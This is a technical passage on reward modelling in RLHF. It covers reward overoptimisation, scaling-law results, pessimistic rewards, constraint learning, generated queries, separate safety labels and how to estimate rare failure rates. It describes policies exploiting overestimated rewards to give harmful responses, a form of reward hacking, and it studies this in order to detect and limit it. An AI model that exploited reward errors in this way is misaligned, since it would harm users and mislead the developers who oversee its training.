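Value of information accounts for a harm if the developer has considered that harm. Suppose a developer must decide whether an AI agent may run a clean-up script on a company's servers. There is a 99% chance that the script is harmless and saves work worth 1, and a 1% chance that it deletes customer data, at a loss of 200. Allowing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so the developer forbids it, which is worth 0. A reliable answer about whether the script is harmless would let the developer allow it in the 99% of cases where it is, so the answer is worth 0.99.

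The developer could instead ask which of two writing styles users prefer. Users are equally likely to prefer either one, and using the preferred style adds 0.1 to the reward. Guessing adds 0.05 on average, so a reliable answer would raise the expected reward by 0.05.

| | Hazard question | Style question |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer (bits) | 0.08 | 1 |
| Value of the answer | 0.99 | 0.05 |

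The style question provides about 12 times as much information as the hazard question, but the hazard question is worth about 20 times as much. If its answer is only 95% reliable, it is still worth 0.84, which is most of its full value.

All of this value comes from allowing a useful script that the developer would forbid without an answer. If the developer puts the probability of harm below 1 in 201, they would allow the script by default, and the answer is valuable because it might prevent the loss. Its value is then 200 times the probability of harm, which is 0.2 at a probability of 0.1%. At 0.01%, the value falls to 0.02, less than that of the style question.

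Underestimating the hazard can therefore lead to both a poor choice of question and a poor decision about the script. A developer who puts the probability at 0.01% when it should be 1% asks about style first, then allows a script with an expected value of −1.01. If the prior rules the hazard out completely, the computed value of asking about it is zero, and no later label can raise its probability above zero.

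### Why training amplifies overestimates

Even a reward model that is almost always right can be dangerous to optimise. A response can get a high fitted reward because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, and training makes both kinds of response more likely.

Suppose the reward model is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 responses. The rewards of these 999 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining response is harmful, with a true reward of −10 and a fitted reward of 5. This model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The table shows the results of best-of-N sampling with this model.

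| N | Chance of a harmful response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.42 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.1 |

As N grows, the true reward first rises, because the reward model usually picks a good response, and then falls as the candidates more often include a harmful one. A KL penalty has a similar effect to limiting N. The optimal policy for this reward model gives a harmful response 1.1% of the time at β = 2, 8% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.5.

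Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling

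d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty weight. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in true reward if the errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward. Such errors account for a fixed share of any gain in fitted reward, so the true reward grows more slowly but never falls. A fall requires unusually large errors among the highest-scoring responses, like the errors on the harmful responses in the table.

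More labels helped in these experiments, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the true reward reached at a given divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that these findings may depend on their training settings.

Underestimating a response's reward usually does less damage than overestimating it, because training moves the policy away from that response. The only loss is the value of a good response that the policy no longer gives. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless and others help. Training can stall for a long time when the policy shifts probability to mediocre responses, so a reward model that scores them too low can speed up progress. Counting a reward model's errors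 is therefore a poor way to judge its safety. With the same number of labels, a developer who wants to avoid disasters should check the responses with the highest fitted rewards before those with the lowest.

### How far a policy can safely move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe KL divergence depends on the number of labels. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, and M comparisons reveal which responses are better. The largest possible gain in reward is roughly proportional to

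√min(log M, K)

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference policy can't increase the gain and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. With best-of-N sampling, K is about log N − 1 for large N, so by this rule ten times as many comparisons would support about ten times as many candidates.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, smaller models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its labels, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best reward for each number of labels, M, grew in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A fit with log M did almost as well in some settings, but fits with M or √M were much worse. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 labels to 300,000 increases it by only 40%.

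This result applies to pairs chosen without any knowledge of their rewards. A developer who looks for overestimates might do better than the formula predicts, but Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. The formula also describes average reward, so a policy within the safe divergence could still cause a disaster in rare cases.

KL divergence is a crude measure of distance for this purpose. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by

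C = E[π(y | q)/π_ref(y | q)]

with y drawn from π, the policy that the developer hopes to match. If π gives only responses that make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output, in the same proportions, C is 1,000. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing responses, there are cases in which the regret is at least ¼√(Cε²). With ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, this is 0.79, although the typical error is only 0.1. The result agrees with the theorem of Fluri and colleagues that low average error does not guarantee low regret, and it adds how fast the possible regret grows as coverage gets worse.

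*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise treats coverage (C) as a factor that multiplies the reward model's error (ε). Collecting more comparisons from the same source reduces ε but leaves C unchanged. If no setting of the reward model's parameters matches the true reward everywhere, ε also eventually stops falling. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited labels. The developer needs labels on the new policy's responses.

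### Penalising uncertain rewards

Until those labels arrive, the developer can train on a pessimistic reward, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one response has a fitted reward of 5 with an interval from −5 to 15, and another has a fitted reward of 2 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.5. A greedy policy picks the first and a pessimistic policy picks the second. If the second response's true reward is 2, the pessimistic policy gets 3 less reward than the greedy one when the first response's true reward is 5, but 7 more when it is −5.

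A pessimistic method doesn't need data that cover every policy training might produce, as in the guarantee of Liu and colleagues. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), it can do about as well as any policy the data cover, even if that policy is not the best one.

The size of the penalty matters when a loss is rare and large. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward by letting an adversary choose the reward distribution, at a cost for departing from the developer's beliefs:

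r̃ = −η log E[exp(−r/η)]

The average is over the developer's beliefs about r, and a smaller η gives the adversary more freedom. If those beliefs are normal with mean μ and variance s², the pessimistic value simplifies to μ − s²/(2η). The clean-up script has an expected value of −1.01, and its pessimistic value is −5.3 at η = 100 and −195 at η = 1. At η = 1, the developer would forbid the script unless the probability of harm were below about 10⁻⁸⁷, a standard that would rule out almost anything useful. A hazard with a prior probability of zero adds no penalty at any η.

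In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unusual responses, so they don't need a list of possible hazards. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar ones, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the fitted reward. They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with best-of-N sampling, at the best N and at N = 512.

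| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best N | 79.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K, N = 512 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, best N | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| MATH-500, N = 512 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, best N | 17.3 | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, N = 512 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two benchmarks that the small network wasn't trained on, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical response worked best. Preferring typical responses is a good defence when the reference policy is usually safe, but it can't catch harmful responses that the policy often gives, because the small network learns to predict their features too.

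Pessimism reduces the damage from an overestimated reward but doesn't correct the estimate. However, the developer can use it to choose what to label. If a response has a high fitted reward and a large penalty, either the response is good and the policy is avoiding it unnecessarily, or its reward is dangerously overestimated. Labeling the response helps the developer tell which.

### Learning which behaviour to rule out

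Developers often know what they want an agent to achieve but not which ways of achieving it people would find unacceptable. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) treats the goal as a known reward and the unacceptable behaviour as an unknown constraint. Each option has a feature vector φ and is acceptable if ψᵀφ ≤ τ. People's answers provide information about the weights ψ. The task is to find the acceptable option with the highest reward.

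Many options can be ruled out without asking whether they are acceptable. Suppose an option with a reward of 5 is known to be acceptable. An option with a reward of 3 can't be the best, so it doesn't matter whether it is acceptable. An option with a reward of 10 that is already known to be unacceptable can also be ruled out. Questions are useful only for options with a reward above 5 that might be acceptable.

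Their algorithm, ACOL, eliminates options in rounds, as RAGE does, using a G-optimal design for the options that are still unsettled. The number of answers needed depends on

xᵀM⁻¹x/(ψᵀx − τ)²

where x is an option's feature vector. This has the same form as the criterion for finding the best response, but the squared distance to the boundary of acceptable behaviour replaces the squared margin. In simulations, adding irrelevant features increased the number of answers that ordinary G-optimality needed but not the number that ACOL needed.

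They also tested ACOL in a driving simulator, where the constraint covered rules such as keeping a distance from other cars. With guaranteed confidence intervals, ACOL needed about 100,000 simulated answers to find the best acceptable way of driving, fewer than the alternatives needed. With narrower intervals that have no guarantee, it still found the correct result after about 1,000 answers.

A constraint also carried over to new situations better than a penalty in the reward. When three vehicles blocked the road, a car with a fixed penalty for getting too close tried to squeeze between them to keep up its speed, while a car with a constraint stopped. The same constraint worked in every situation, but the penalty had to be different for each one.

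ACOL's queries may include unacceptable options, which is harmless in a simulator. When Lindner and colleagues restricted a competing method to options already known to be acceptable, it learned much more slowly. If trying an option could do real harm, a developer can describe it to people instead of carrying it out. An agent can treat every unverified side effect as forbidden, plan the best behaviour under that assumption, and ask only about side effects that would allow a better plan if permitted. For example, an agent tidying a user's files would ask about deleting old backups only if it needed the space. This approach requires a complete list of possible side effects, and ACOL can only learn a constraint that depends on the features it has.

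### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

When the pool contains no examples of a hazard, the developer can generate some. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a model of how the environment works and use it to make up trajectories for people to judge. Their method, ReQueST, generates four kinds:

- trajectories on which several reward models disagree;
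- trajectories with the highest fitted reward, to expose overestimates;
- trajectories with the lowest fitted reward, to add examples of unsafe behaviour;
- trajectories unlike any that people have judged before.

The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A term in the objective keeps the trajectories realistic enough to judge.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started next to the goal and far from the trap during training, but near the trap in the final test. Two methods collected feedback only on behaviour the agent had carried out in training. Their reward models never learned about the trap, and 75% of their final runs ended in it. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods' reward models also overestimated the reward for continuing past the goal towards the trap. ReQueST corrected this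 overestimate by collecting feedback on behaviour with a high fitted reward.

The test was designed so that methods limited to real behaviour would fail, and a program with access to the true reward answered the questions. The best degree of realism varied by task. In the trap task, ReQueST worked when the made-up trajectories could ignore the rules of movement, but in a car-racing game with the same training and test conditions, realistic trajectories worked best. ReQueST can show people only what its model of the environment can generate. To train that model, an agent has to explore the environment or the developer has to supply recordings. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

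For a language model, the second kind of question is easy to produce. The developer samples many responses, keeps those with the highest fitted reward and has people judge them. Each of these labels is far more likely to reveal the problem than a label on a random pair. In the example with one harmful response in 1,000, a random pair contains a harmful response about 0.2% of the time, while the candidate with the highest fitted reward out of 1,000 is harmful 63% of the time.

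### Separate labels for safety

A single label for overall quality can hide a safety problem, because a labeller may prefer a helpful answer despite a small risk. Developers can instead collect one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, at the price of two labels per pair. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, reduce this cost by choosing which question to ask about each pair. Their method, OGC-DPO, estimates for each objective k the probability pₖ that a judge prefers the first response. It scores a question by

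|p − pₖ| × √(gᵀVₖ⁻¹g)

where p is the current policy's implied probability and g is the direction in which a label on the pair would change the policy. The first factor is large if the policy disagrees with that objective. The second is large if earlier labels for the same objective provide little information in that direction. A label on helpfulness therefore doesn't reduce the score of a harmlessness question about the same pair.

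They compared the methods on a dataset of safety-related prompts with 1,800 labels each. The table gives the results for the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5.

| Selection rule | Average reward | Reward on the worse objective |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.37 | 5.43 |
| ActiveDPO | 8.56 | 1.58 |
| APO | 8.61 | 1.96 |
| OGC-DPO | 10.72 | 6.74 |

ActiveDPO and APO made this model more harmless but less helpful than it was before training, so their low scores do not indicate a safety failure. The results do show that an active selection rule that does not treat objectives separately can do worse than random choice on one objective while improving another. Objectives can disagree when, for example, the most helpful answer to a request is also dangerous. Leaving out pairs on which the objectives disagreed lowered OGC-DPO's average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

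Reward models provided both the labels and the scores. The harmlessness score is also an average over prompts, so it can stay high even if one answer in 10,000 is disastrous. Separate labels prevent helpfulness from outweighing safety, but the developer still has to find the rare prompts that lead to disastrous answers.

Using a separate safety objective to make bad outputs less likely usually reduces the average return. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that this happens when training with a KL penalty is close to the optimum. By definition, any policy other than the optimum scores lower on the same training objective. A developer who accepts the reduction is in effect judging that the reward understates the harm.

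### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The methods above help a developer find failures, but they don't show how often the policy will fail in use. Measuring the rate requires a random sample of the prompts and responses that occur in use. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n random labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

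n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labels with no failures, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure turns up, these numbers rise to about 4,700 and 4.7 million. If labellers recognise only half of the failures, the number of labels needed doubles. No realistic labelling budget is large enough to show that the rarest disasters are below an acceptable rate.

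A targeted search can't replace this sample. Suppose a filter flags 1% of a large pool of responses as risky, 6% of the flagged responses are failures, and none of the others are. The overall failure rate is then 0.06%. A developer who labels 1,000 random responses has a 55% chance of finding no failures, in which case they could still conclude that the rate is below 0.3%. A developer who labels 500 flagged responses and 500 of the rest will find about 30 failures, which is much more useful for correcting the reward model. But finding no failures among the 500 unflagged responses only shows that their failure rate is below 0.6%, so the upper limit on the overall rate is nearly 0.7%.

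The raw failure rate in the second sample is 3%, which is 50 times too high. To correct it, the developer has to weight each label by how unlikely it was to be chosen. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, work out the correct weights when the choice of each label depends on earlier ones. With a pool of N items and M labels in total, the weight on the m-th label is

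v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/[(N − m + 1)q] − 1)

where q is the probability with which the selection rule chose that item from those still unlabelled. If the rule chooses at random, every weight is 1. When M is much smaller than N, the weight is approximately 1/(Nq), so an item that was ten times less likely to be chosen than under random selection counts ten times.

The weights remove the bias only if every unlabelled pair has some chance of selection. D-optimal selection and most other greedy rules always take the highest-scoring pair, so every other pair has zero probability of being selected. The estimate then leaves out any failures among the pairs the rule would never choose. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time. If a developer does this for 10% of the labels, a pair the rule would otherwise ignore has a weight of about 10. A failure among such pairs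 can then affect the estimate, though with so few random labels the developer may well not find one.

Using the same weights in training may not help. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression but were useless or harmful when training neural networks, where the bias from active selection can help the model generalise. The weights are safer for measurement, but the estimate is unbiased only if the developer did not train the model on the same labels. A developer therefore needs some labels for finding and correcting failures, and a separate random sample, kept out of training, for estimating how many remain.
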